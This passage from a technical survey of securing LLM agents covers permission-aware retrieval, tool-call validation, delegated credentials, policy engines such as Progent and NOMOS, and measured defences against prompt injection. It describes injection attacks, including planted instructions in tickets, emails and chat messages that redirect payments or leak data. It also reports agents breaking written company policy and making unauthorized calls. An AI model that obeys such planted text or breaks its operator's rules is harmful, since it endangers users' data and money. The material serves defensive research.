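They attribute the zero to row-level filtering by the database and conclude that no one can forget the filter. However, the query they print has the tenant condition in its `WHERE` clause, as the shop's query above does, so a programmer who writes another query could leave it out. Row-level security in the strict sense removes this risk by attaching the rule to the table, so that the database applies it to every query. The application still has to tell the database correctly which customer it is serving, and it must not connect through an account that is exempt from the rule.

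Liu, Wang and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey that late checks are much riskier than early ones. They cite a study by Rohith Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorized text on 86.1% of queries. Arceo and Narsing measured zero leakage for the same order of steps, probably because the two studies count different events. According to Sibo Liu, Namboothiri argues that authorization should come before any learned component, so forbidden text that reaches a re-ranking model would already count as exposed. Arceo and Narsing count only what the search finally returns. The difference matters for the shop if the re-ranking model runs on another company's servers, or if a log keeps the unfiltered results.

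Filtering late can also reveal information about records the user never receives. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) shows that in several widely used databases, response times or relevance scores can disclose the contents of hidden records to a user who is allowed to send many flexible queries. PostgreSQL's row-level security is affected because the database sometimes speeds up a query by evaluating part of it before the permission rule. The shop can reduce the exposure by limiting its assistant to a few fixed kinds of query.

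Some researchers are trying to build permissions into the vectors. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes schemes that transform vectors differently for each access policy, so that a query matches only documents under the same policy. The paper distinguishes these schemes from label filters, separate indexes and external gateways, which use explicit rules about who may read what. Explicit rules are easier for the shop to inspect and correct.

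### When several people read the answer

So far, only the person who asks has read the answer. Suppose instead that Ben asks the assistant to draft a reply to Ana. Ben is allowed to read every ticket, so a search with his permissions can properly return the neighbour's complaint. But the draft then goes to Ana, who isn't allowed to read that complaint.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore require that every participant be entitled to everything the application retrieves. If *R*(*u*) is the set of documents that user *u* may read, a draft for Ben and Ana may draw only on

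*R*(Ben) ∩ *R*(Ana),

the documents that both may read. If Ben copies the courier's manager into the email, the set shrinks again. In a shared document, everyone with access to it counts as a reader. This rule would also have stopped the case that led Bhatt and colleagues to propose it, in which an outsider's email steers an entitled user's assistant into revealing that user's data.

The rule also excludes useful information. An internal note about Tuesday's flood at the courier's depot would help Ben write a better reply, but the assistant cannot use it because Ana is not allowed to read internal notes. Where a person reviews each draft, Bhatt and colleagues allow the application to ask for consent before it uses such a source. Ben could then release the note about the flood and hold back the neighbour's ticket. An assistant that sends emails without review has to leave both out.

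Long-term memory raises the same question across conversations. Sibo Liu's system labels each remembered item with its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it. An item with audience *A* may enter the prompt for a conversation with viewers *V* only if

*V* ⊆ *A*,

that is, if everyone now present belongs to the original audience. Something that Ana told Ben and the assistant can come up again when Ben is alone, but not when Ana's neighbour has joined. If the assistant summarizes two items in one text that it cannot divide, the summary's audience consists only of the people who belong to both original audiences. When the software cannot establish who is present, it uses public items only.

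Sibo Liu tested the rule on 10,000 artificial conversation histories. Memory search without audience labels put at least one forbidden item into 82% of the prompts it assembled. With the labels, none of 200,000 prompts contained one. The labels also raised the share of useful, permitted memories among the top five by 30 percentage points, because other people's facts no longer took up places. The guarantee holds only if the messaging service identifies people correctly and every route from memory to the model goes through the check. It also covers only the people present, so Ana can still forward whatever she receives.

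### What fine-tuning does to permissions

All these filters work because each document remains a separate object until someone asks for it. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on an organization's own documents, removes that separation. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers a little for each document, leaving no part identifiable as Ana's ticket that software could withhold from her neighbour. The model may later repeat a passage word for word. It may also paraphrase a confidential policy, which a filter looking for copied text would miss.

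Bhatt and colleagues therefore check permission for the whole model instead of for each document. A person may use a model fine-tuned on a set of documents only if that person may read every document in the set. They consider weaker protections insufficient, including differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit what the model can reveal about any one record. Differential privacy still permits some leakage, and a company's secrets are often spread over many related records.

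In the shop, support staff may read tickets and delivery policies, while the accounts department may read the refund ledger and delivery policies. If the shop trains a model on all three, neither department may use it. The shop can instead train one model for everyone on the policies alone, or a separate model for each department on the policies and that department's own records. A model that serves more departments can therefore learn from fewer documents.

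For a large company, choosing the people and documents is a problem in graph theory. If a line joins each person or group to each document they may read, a safe combination is one in which everyone chosen has a line to every chosen document. This is called a biclique. Finding the one with the most lines is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. As a shortcut, Bhatt and colleagues take each distinct access list, collect all documents open to everyone on it, and then add anyone else who may read all of those documents. This tends to work because a few lists often govern most of a company's files. Bhatt and colleagues work for Microsoft, which offers a version of the method in its Copilot Tuning product, so they are also arguing for their employer's design.

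Changes in permission are harder to handle. If Ben leaves the support department, a permission-aware search can stop returning tickets to him as soon as it receives his new rights. A model trained on the tickets retains what it learned, so the shop can only revoke his access to the whole model. If the shop restricts a single ticket that a whole department could previously read, it has to withdraw the model from that department or retrain it without the ticket. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing access lists to future work.

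The requirement also applies when an application combines search with a fine-tuned model. When Ben drafts his reply to Ana, both the documents searched and the data used to train the model must be ones that both of them are allowed to read. The support department's model was fine-tuned on tickets that Ana isn't allowed to read, so the application has to switch to a general model that wasn't trained on them.

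## How is an action proposed by the model checked before it runs?

A search that goes wrong can show Ana text she should not see. A wrong call to `issue_refund` pays out money that the shop may never get back, so the application has to check each proposed refund before it runs. The model supplies a function name and a short text such as

`{"order": "48120377", "amount": "40.00", "method": "card", "reason": "Parcel lost"}`

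Outsiders can influence this text, and the code should trust it no more than a form submitted from a stranger's browser.

### A refund, line by line

The shop's check could look like this. If `parse` cannot read the text, or any `require` fails, the code records the refusal and stops.

```
refund(text, session):
    call = parse(text)
    require fields(call) == {order, amount, method, reason}
    number = remove_spaces(call.order)
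    cents  = to_cents(call.amount)
    require number has 8 digits and cents > 0
    require call.method in {"card", "voucher"}
    require length(call.reason) <= 300

    user = session.user                      # from the login
    require policy has a rule for (user.role, "issue_refund")
    order = find_and_lock(number)
    require order exists and order.customer == user
    require order.status == "lost"
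    require cents <= order.paid - order.refunded

    right = payment_right(order, cents, valid_for = "60 seconds")
    record("allowed", user, call)
    record(pay(right, call.method))
```

Suppose the courier lost Ana's parcel, for which she paid 40 euros. A call for 40 euros passes every check. If the model proposes 4,000 euros, the text is still valid, the amount is positive and the order is Ana's, but the last `require` stops the call because the amount is more than she paid. A call for 40 euros on her neighbour's order fails earlier, at the line that compares the order's customer with the logged-in user, even if the courier lost the neighbour's parcel too.

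### What goes wrong without a step

Parsing turns the text into named values, and the code should do it only once. A text can contain the field `amount` twice, and some parsers keep the first value while others keep the last. If the check reads 40 but the payment service parses the original text again and reads 4,000, the shop pays a refund of 4,000 after approving one of 40. Later steps should therefore receive the parsed values, not the original text.

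An unknown field is dangerous for a similar reason. The check may ignore a `currency` field that the payment service uses, so a payment of 40 Kuwaiti dinars could pass a 100-euro limit even though it is worth more than that.

Values need a standard form before the code compares them. "4.000" means four in English notation and four thousand in German. If the limit check parses it as four euros and the payment service parses it as four thousand, a refund of four thousand euros passes the check. The pseudocode avoids this by converting the amount to a whole number of cents, which every later line uses.

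The test that the amount is above zero catches negative refunds, which would otherwise satisfy the limit at the end because minus forty is less than forty.

The user's identity comes from the login, as in the permission-aware search, and `issue_refund` has no argument for it. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, likewise lets the application pass the identity to the authorization code separately from the conversation.

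The ownership check has to come before the amount check. Otherwise Ana could name her neighbour's order and learn from the error message whether her guess was above or below the price. For an order of up to 1,000 euros, she would find the price to the cent in about 17 attempts by halving the range each time. For the same reason, the system should give the same refusal for an order that belongs to someone else as for one that does not exist.

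A check can also be out of date by the time the action runs. If the application confirms at the start of a conversation that the parcel is lost and pays an hour later, the courier may have found the parcel in the meantime. If two calls arrive at the same moment, the application could check both before recording either refund, and pay 40 euros twice. The code therefore locks the order when reading it and unlocks it only after recording the payment.

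The last steps limit and document the damage if an earlier line contains a mistake. The payment service receives permission only to pay 40 euros for one order within a minute, so it can refuse anything else. The system logs the payment before making it because a crash between the two steps could otherwise leave a payment with no record.

### What persuasion can and cannot change

The code checks the proposed call against the login and the shop's records, and does not use the conversation as input. Ana can persuade the model to propose a different call, but she cannot make the code accept a call that it would otherwise reject from her. At best she gets a refund that the same code would have granted if she had filled in a form on the shop's website.

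This reassurance covers only the rules in the code. Suppose the shop also wants customers to wait ten days before a refund, because many lost parcels turn up, but someone wrote this rule only in the system message, not in the refund function. Enforcing it then depends on the model, and Ana may get the model to ignore it on the second day.

Models often break such rules, even when nobody attacks them. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured this on τ²-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers under a written company policy. The agent used Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, with the policy in its prompt. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the calls that changed data broke a rule, most often because the agent acted without the customer's confirmation. The figure is 36.8% if one "yes" may cover several announced changes. A stronger model might do better, but the shop would still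 be relying on it to follow the rules.

Enforcing the ten-day rule takes one more `require` check. There is no obvious way to write a rule such as "be generous to loyal customers who are upset" in code, and users may still be able to persuade the model to misapply it.

### Whose rights the assistant uses

Many applications have no equivalent of the one-minute payment right. Their developers give the agent its own account with access to everything any user might need, and the agent authenticates with a static key, a long secret that works for whoever holds it. As Surapani and colleagues point out, a service that receives such a key cannot distinguish an intended call from an injected one. The key also doesn't identify the user the agent is acting for. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises developers to assume that an agent can do anything its credentials permit. With a broad account, the code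 in front of the tools is therefore the shop's only protection, and one missing condition in that code can expose every order.

Alternatively, the assistant can act with rights that the user delegates to it. OAuth is the usual standard for this. When Ben logs in, an authorization server issues the assistant a token that lists the permitted operations, called scopes, and expires after a set time. Each service can then check Ben's rights itself instead of relying on the assistant.

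Ben's rights are still more than the assistant needs. He may be allowed to change prices, which has nothing to do with answering tickets. A call should have only the rights in

Ben's rights ∩ the assistant's rights ∩ the rights the task needs.

Only the third set would block the attack in the planted ticket. A token with all of Ben's rights would allow it, but a token for summarizing the day's tickets would permit only reading them.

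Ordinary OAuth scopes are too coarse for that. Surapani and colleagues give the example of `email.send`, which permits sending email without recording the recipient or purpose. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can attach details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to translate Ben's sentence into those details.

Expiry times have a similar weakness, because they aren't tied to the end of the task. A one-hour token remains valid for 55 minutes after a five-minute summary, and it expires partway through a job that takes longer than an hour. Surapani and colleagues therefore discuss limiting how many times a right can be used and ending it early on events such as the completion of the task. When people are frequently asked to renew approval, they tire of the requests and grant broad permissions to make them stop.

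### When one agent calls another

Rights can also grow by accident as work passes from one agent to the next. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The agent forwards the request to a finance agent without specifying that the task was only to read. The finance agent has a valid payment credential and makes the payment. The payment service can identify the finance agent but has no way to check whether the user asked for the payment.

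To prevent this, each agent should pass on at most the rights it received. If *S*₀ is what the user delegated and *S*ᵢ is what the *i*-th agent in the chain may do, then

*S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ ⊇ …,

and no right should expire later than the one it came from. Tokens called macaroons support this directly. An agent that holds one can add restrictions, for example to one recipient or to ten minutes, before handing it to the next agent, which cannot remove them. The service at the end of the chain has to understand the restrictions, or it cannot apply them. Surapani and colleagues find several early proposals of this kind for agents, but do not regard the matter as settled.

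In the shop, Ben's assistant could hand the day's tickets to a second agent that is allowed to read them but not to call any other tool. If a planted instruction takes over this agent, the agent can't open the customer list, but it can write the instruction into its summary. That summary goes back to the assistant, which has broader permissions, so the assistant's own calls still need the same checks.

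### Refusing what no rule allows

In September 2026, specialists from AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, published guidance for companies that run agents. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, they consider refusing tool calls by default the most critical pattern in agent security. A policy engine, which is software that evaluates authorization rules, should check every call, and a call should run only if a rule permits it. The guidance names two engines, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. The specialists also advise companies to send high-impact actions to a person, however confident the model is, and to store every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter them.

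The Strands Agents documentation illustrates the effect with an example. The agent has a search tool and a delete tool, and the Cedar policy contains one statement, which permits searching. When a user asks the agent to search for some reports and then delete record 42, the search runs and the deletion doesn't, even though no rule forbids it.

Refusing by default protects the shop when someone forgets to write a rule. Suppose the shop adds a fifth tool, `change_address`, without a rule for it. The tool does not work, and somebody will soon complain. If the software instead allows by default, anyone can use the tool on any order, and the shop may not discover the mistake until an attacker exploits it.

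AWS's announcement of the guidance, *Agentic security*, adds that each agent should have its own identity with temporary, limited credentials, and that each request needs separate authorization. AWS bases these recommendations on experience rather than tests. It also has a commercial interest, since it developed Cedar and sells security services for agents, and the SANS Institute lists it as sponsor of a related talk. Still, the central advice is much older than AI agents and agrees with OWASP's recommendations for software in general.

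Refusal by default protects only the calls that pass through the check, so the check's position matters. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions and find a trade-off between context and coverage. A check close to the model can take the task and the conversation into account, but other code may call the tool without passing through it. A check inside the payment service covers every payment but may receive only a credential and an amount. Surapani and colleagues recommend several checks in different places.

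The rules can also allow too much. If Ben's role has to cover everything he does in a year, it permits far more than he needs for a single task. Writing narrower rules by hand for each request would take longer than doing the task.

### Rules for a single task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a language model write these narrow rules, while ordinary code enforces them. Each rule has the form

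*effect* *tool* when { *conditions* }, fallback *action*.

The effect is "allow" or "forbid". The conditions concern the tool's arguments and can compare values, look them up in a list or match them against a text pattern. The fallback determines what happens to a blocked call. Progent can stop the agent, consult the user or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. If Ben asks the assistant to send Ana an update, a rule for this task might be

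`allow send_email when { to == "ana@example.com" }, fallback "Recipient not allowed"`

The code applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule matches. A call *c* therefore runs only if

no "forbid" rule matches *c*, and at least one "allow" rule matches *c*.

At the start, the model that writes the rules is given only the user's request and the list of tools, which is often too little to finish the task. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. The first rules permit only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack, so the agent needs more tools. One of those recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also require a new tool. Both the legitimate extension of the rules and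 the malicious one come from text that the agent has read.

Progent does not rely on the model to tell them apart. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a proposed new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical conditions can hold together, makes this comparison. An update that limits Slack messages to the user's own account passes because it only removes permitted calls. An update that would allow any new call needs approval from a person or a setting chosen in advance. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that between approvals the set of permitted calls can shrink but never grow, even if an attacker controls the model that writes the rules.

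The Progent paper reports that, in tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On the Agent Security Bench, the rates were 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. The paper also reports that the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as it did without Progent. On AgentDojo, the initial rules, without later updates, reduced the rate to 2.5%. Most of the remaining attacks on the Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task required. Rules written by hand stopped these attacks too.

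The headline figures are weak evidence about monotonic confinement, because the software approved every extension automatically in these runs. Shi and colleagues chose this setting to represent a careless user. The 1.0% figure therefore reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules, tested against attacks that were not aimed at Progent. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every extension on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were extensions, so reviewing them may be manageable.

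*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that planted text may cause an update that loosens those rules. The solver detects the loosening, but it cannot check whether the person who approves it is making a mistake. It also does not evaluate the first policy, which may be too broad.

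Progent also assumes that the user is honest, which is a more basic limit for the shop. It derives permissions from the request, so if Ana asks for a refund on a parcel that arrived, the model may well write a rule that allows it. Progent can protect Ben from a stranger's ticket, but it does not stop Ana from cheating the shop. Shi and colleagues provide for fixed rules that take priority over those for the task, and the shop's refund conditions would belong among these fixed rules.

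The software must also identify which words came from the user. When a conversation becomes too long for a model, many agents replace the older part with a summary written by another model. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, found that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex inserted this summary as if it were a message from the user in all 1,108 cases they recorded. They then had Progent write new rules for each request. In one test, the user had named the landlord's account, a planted notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. The code would have accepted the attacker's account in 91% of cases when the rules were derived from the summary, but in none when they were derived from the user's own messages. In their remedy, which resembles the refund function's treatment of identity, the software authenticates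 each message when the user sends it and later passes the exact words to the model that writes the rules. The agent continues to work from the summary.

### Rules compiled from a written policy

Companies often already have a document that sets out their rules. NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues developed at the company Corners, takes four passes to turn such a document into code-enforced rules before the agent starts work.

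1. Ordinary code divides the document into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules. It does so five times, and the software keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced.
3. Ordinary code compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that cannot work.
4. The software writes out the remaining rules together with the sentences they came from.

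The model can only choose conditions from a list that a person prepared, with entries such as "the user has confirmed" or "the ticket is basic economy". A rule either forbids a tool while its condition holds or blocks the tool until the condition holds. The second type is safer when information is missing. If the software has no record of whether the user confirmed, a rule that requires confirmation blocks the call, while a rule that forbids unconfirmed calls might allow it.

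The third pass was essential because some of the rules the model produced were defective. It turned a clause about authenticating the user before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the user was authenticated. Every conversation would have failed at the first step. Another rule required the customer's confirmation before the agent could look up a flight. Such defects affected 29 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 7 of 53 for a retailer. In a separate trial without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could never have worked.

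Some faulty rules are well formed, and their faults appear only in use. NOMOS therefore replays its rules against recorded conversations of an agent that ran without them. In the rules for a telephone company, the model had turned a clause about checking that a bill is overdue into a rule against requesting payment of overdue bills. The replay showed that this rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that ended well.

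While the agent works, the software decides whether to allow each action in a few microseconds, without using a model. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the agent claims that the customer has approved a change, perhaps because it read so in a ticket, the software ignores the claim. Each confirmation also counts only once, so the agent must ask again before the next change. For the shop, even the user's messages would not be a reliable enough source for some facts, such as whether a parcel is lost.

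Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench and on the four parts of AgentDojo. In the first two rows of the table, the middle columns give the share of data-changing calls that broke the written policy; in the other rows, they give the attack success rate.

| Test | Without NOMOS | With NOMOS | Tasks completed without | Tasks completed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% | 2.6% | 39.2% | 47.6% |
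| Retail | 30.8% | 6.9% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Yu and colleagues counted violations using a second set of rules that they had written by hand, so NOMOS was not used to evaluate itself. With NOMOS in place, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353, but most of the changes it no longer made had been violations. An improper cancellation spoils the task, so blocking it could help the agent succeed. The difference in success on single attempts could be due to chance, but the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three attempts rose more clearly, from 23% to 37%.

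In the retail tasks, 40 violations remained. Of these, 21 fell under two clauses for which NOMOS had produced no rule, covering refunds to the wrong payment method and exchanges of an item for itself. Like the shop's ten-day wait, these are business rules that were not encoded, and the agent broke them in the same way as before.

AgentDojo comes without written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote one for each part. They acknowledge that they had the attacks in view when writing the policies for Slack, travel and workspace, which makes those results weaker evidence than the ones from τ²-bench. For Slack, NOMOS permitted changes only to channels, people and addresses that the user had named. This simple rule refused attacks, but it also refused many legitimate tasks that require the agent to find these by reading.

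The two systems fail in different cases because their rules come from different sources. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the banking tasks, where 5.6% of attacks still succeeded. Most of these exploited requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name a recipient, so a policy derived from the request could not restrict the payment to the right recipient. NOMOS took its rule from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to recipients the user has named or paid before. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent redirected an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, and the rule allowed it.

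## How much does each control contribute, alone and combined?

The tests of Progent and NOMOS measured whole systems, so when an attack fails, it is unclear whether the rules about tools, the rules about arguments or the model's own refusal to follow the planted text stopped it. Researchers can separate these effects by repeating the same attacks and adding or removing one control each time. Three studies from 2026 did this with different tasks, models and kinds of control.

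### Splitting an email assistant in two

In *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, Cheng and Tsao (2026) tested an assistant much like Ben's, which reads a user's email and can send email. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attacker tried to get the assistant to send a message the user never asked for and, in one scenario, to include a confidential budget figure.

The attacks came from a public contest that Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLMail-Inject*. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 people wrote emails meant to manipulate a simulated assistant, getting feedback after every attempt. Many of the successful emails look like ordinary office correspondence. Cheng and Tsao took 22,899 different emails that had worked in the contest's first phase and sent them to a single agent running GPT-5 mini. Of these, 649 (2.83%) succeeded.

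They then tried the same 649 emails on three other designs. In the first, the single agent had to write its summary in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields were the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. In the second, they split the agent into a reader, which saw the emails but could only store a summary, and an actor, which could send email but saw only the summary. The third combined the split with the JSON format.

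| Design | Successful attacks, of 649 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, JSON summaries | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents, JSON summaries | 0 | 0% |

The split works so well because the platform gives the model that reads the planted text no tool for sending email, so the text cannot make it send one. With JSON summaries alone, that model is still allowed to send email. The JSON format also leaves a gap because the summary of the body can contain any sentence, like the reason field of `issue_refund`. Attacks that had to extract the budget figure succeeded most often against this design, in 28.3% of cases.

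The 14.18% figure measures the effect of the format, not of input validation. Cheng and Tsao did write a validator that searched the summaries for email addresses, pieces of tool calls and well-known injection phrases, but it only logged what it found and let every summary through. A validator that blocked its matches might have stopped more attacks, but it would also have blocked legitimate summaries that mention an email address.

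According to the validator's log, injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries in the design with both measures. The actor read those summaries and was able to send email, but did not do so in any of the 649 runs. Cheng and Tsao call their defence structural, meaning that it holds however the model behaves. That is true of the reader, which has no tool to misuse, but the actor's result depended on the model's behaviour. They acknowledge that the defence would weaken if attackers found instructions that survive the summary.

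The way Cheng and Tsao chose the 649 emails also affects the numbers. A model's output varies from run to run, so an email that worked once may fail the next time. The 100% in the first row results from this selection, and some of the drop in the other rows would probably have occurred without any defence. Cheng and Tsao did not test the remaining 22,250 emails against the new designs, but they assume that none would have succeeded when they convert their result for two agents into a rate of 0.009% of all emails.

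The last two rows of the table are too close to rank. Zero successes in 649 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.5%, so the experiment does not show that the JSON format helps once the agents are separate. Nobody wrote new attacks for the two-agent design. The contestants had adapted their emails to a single agent with older models, and had no reason to write one that would still work after being summarized.

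Cheng and Tsao did not measure whether the assistant could still do its job. In the contest, the user only asked for summaries or information, so no legitimate task needed the sending tool. A shop whose assistant only summarizes tickets could remove `send_email` and get the same protection. A task such as replying to Ana is harder, because the actor has to send something based on what the reader found.

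Even the 2.83% for the single agent depends heavily on the test. Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed contest attacks on GPT-5 mini, and 47% succeeded. The two teams used different software around the model and may have selected different emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues also counted any unauthorized call to the sending tool as a success. Knowing which model an application uses is therefore not enough to predict how often it will follow planted text.

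### Four monitors on the same tasks

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared a wider range of controls. It used 13 tasks written for an agent whose 12 tools let it read files and email, send messages, write files and change the settings of industrial equipment. Each attack planted an instruction in something the agent had to read. A separate program checked, independently of the defence under test, whether the agent had caused an unauthorized effect.

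Four of the defences were monitors, enforcement points that check each proposed tool call in ordinary code. The weakest checks only whether the tool is on an allowed list. Two others also check the arguments, one naively and the other with code hardened against values in unusual forms, such as a second recipient added to a list or a file path that leads out of its folder. The strictest monitor limits the agent to the recipients, files and values that the user's request calls for, and restricts where confidential data may go.

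Aljumaily and colleagues tested each defence in 156 attack episodes on each of two open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and the larger Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the share of episodes in which the model proposed the attacker's call and the share in which the attacker's goal was carried out.

| Defence | 1.5B, proposed | 1.5B, carried out | 7B, proposed | 7B, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
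| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and marked text (spotlighting) | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Rights bound to the task | 64% | 1% | 84% | 8% |
| Task-bound rights, spotlighting and a detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

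The warning, the spotlighting and the detector change what the model proposes, but the monitors barely do. With the strictest monitor in place, the 7B model still proposed the attacker's call in 84% of episodes, and the code refused most of those calls.

A list of allowed tools achieved little by itself because many attacks use a tool that the task needs. If Ben asks the assistant to email Ana, the list has to include `send_email`, and an attacker only needs to change the recipient. Checking the arguments reduced attack success the most, from 67% to about 21% on the 7B model.

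The naive and hardened checks performed equally well in these runs, apparently because the models copied the attacker's values without changing their form. To test against a more inventive attacker, Aljumaily and colleagues sent 33 versions of harmful calls directly to each monitor, without a model. The tool list let through 27 of them, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound rights 1, so a test with only ordinary attacks would have missed the difference between the naive and hardened checks.

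All the attacks that got past the strictest monitor, 2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger, belonged to one task, in which the agent wrote a false pressure reading into a report it was allowed to write. Each task had 12 attack episodes, so the larger 7B model's 8% rate came from failing this one task every time and none of the other twelve. If two of the thirteen tasks had been of this kind, the rate could have been 15%, and with none it would have been zero.

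The effect of repeated attempts fits this pattern, because the monitor limits how high an attacker's success rate can go and the model affects how quickly it gets there. Aljumaily and colleagues used the measured rates to calculate how often an attacker would succeed within ten attempts, using the most effective type of attack against each defence. With only the warning in the prompt, success on the 1.5B model rises from 67% at the first attempt to 91%. With task-bound rights it rises from 4% to 8%, which again corresponds to the one open task, and further attempts cannot raise it. With the hardened checks, success levels off at 23%, or three tasks in thirteen, for both models.

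The low ceiling for task-bound rights results partly from the test's design. Aljumaily and colleagues point out that the rights in the strictest monitor exactly match the list the judging program used to decide what was authorized. The result therefore shows what a nearly perfect policy can do, whereas a company writing its own policy will make mistakes. The researchers also created the 13 tasks themselves and do not claim that they reflect how often such tasks occur in practice.

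To check the judging program, two of the researchers labelled 200 episodes by hand. They agreed with each other on 96% of them, and the program gave the same answer on all of those. It did miss some paraphrases of the attacker's goal, such as a report that said in different words that the pressure was normal, so the rates are probably slightly low.

The monitors hardly affected the larger model's performance on ordinary tasks. It completed 99% of them both without a defence and with task-bound rights. The smaller model improved from 50% to 71%. Without a monitor, it made unauthorized calls of its own in 40% of ordinary episodes, and blocking those calls often returned it to the task. Adding spotlighting and the detector lowered its completion rate to 44%.

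For the 7B model, spotlighting and a detector together did better than any monitor alone, with no successful attack in 156 episodes and no loss of ordinary tasks. However, the attacks were fixed, and nobody tried to write one that the detector would miss. In the email contest, teams did try to get past the defences. In the first phase, about 17% of the teams that took on GPT-4o mini in the hardest scenario got past all the defences at once, compared with 60% against a text classifier alone. After the organizers strengthened the defences, nobody beat the full set with GPT-4o mini. But when the organizers combined several of the contest's detectors, with the same thresholds and prompts, the combination flagged 10% of 1,000 genuine business emails.

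### What only the simulation covers

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human approval, missing rules and an adaptive attacker rather than testing them with a real model. They used real code for the tools and monitors but one formula for the agent and another for the human reviewer, so the results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

In the worst case simulated, the model always obeys the attacker and tries every known variant of every attack. Each episode was scored by its most serious unauthorized action, from 3 for writing a file to 10 for sending out confidential data, and the scores were averaged. Some of the monitor's rules were then removed at random.

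| Share of rules present | Harm, task-bound rights | Harm, with human review added |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 80% | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 3.21 | 2.17 |
| 40% | 5.32 | 4.43 |
| 20% | 7.60 | 6.80 |
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 |

Harm more than doubles when a fifth of the rules are missing. A human reviewer reduces harm at every level of missing rules except the last, but cannot make up for a policy that lacks most of its rules. The exact values depend on the tasks and the severity scale. The trend matches the measured results for NOMOS, which also let violations through where it had no rule.

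The simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of bad requests and gets worse with workload and repeated requests. Without a monitor, the reviewer failed completely, and the attacker achieved a severe action in every episode. Fatigue was not the main reason. With fatigue and the effect of repeated requests both switched off, severe actions still occurred in 92.6% of episodes, because someone who misses one bad request in ten will miss at least one in ten requests with probability

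1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%,

and an attacker can keep asking. A limit on requests helped. If the software refused everything after the first request in an episode, severe actions fell to 17.3%, and with a limit of four requests they stood at 73.2%.

With the strictest monitor in place, asking a person to approve only the most dangerous actions changed nothing, because the monitor had already blocked all the bad ones. Having the person review less serious actions after the agent had read untrusted content reduced harm from 0.69 to 0.26, with about one approval request for every two ordinary tasks. If the software failed to detect that the agent had read untrusted content, harm returned to 0.69 but went no higher, because the monitor did not depend on the reviewer.

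Some of the simulation's assumptions did not hold for a real model. Its formula assumes that a model obeys more often as attacks get stronger. When Aljumaily and colleagues tested six kinds of attack on the 1.5B model, one ranked as medium strength succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the three ranked above it succeeded in 4% or less. The simulation also assumes that a persistent attacker will eventually defeat every defence that works through the prompt or a detector. The measured results support this for a warning in the prompt but not for the detector, although a fair test of the detector would need attacks designed to beat it.

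### The same policy in the prompt and in code

Unlike those two experiments, *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule that the model is asked to follow with the same rule enforced by software. AIRGuard is a guard placed between an agent and its tools. Under its policy, text the agent reads may inform its work, but only the user, the operator's policy or explicit consent can authorize an action.

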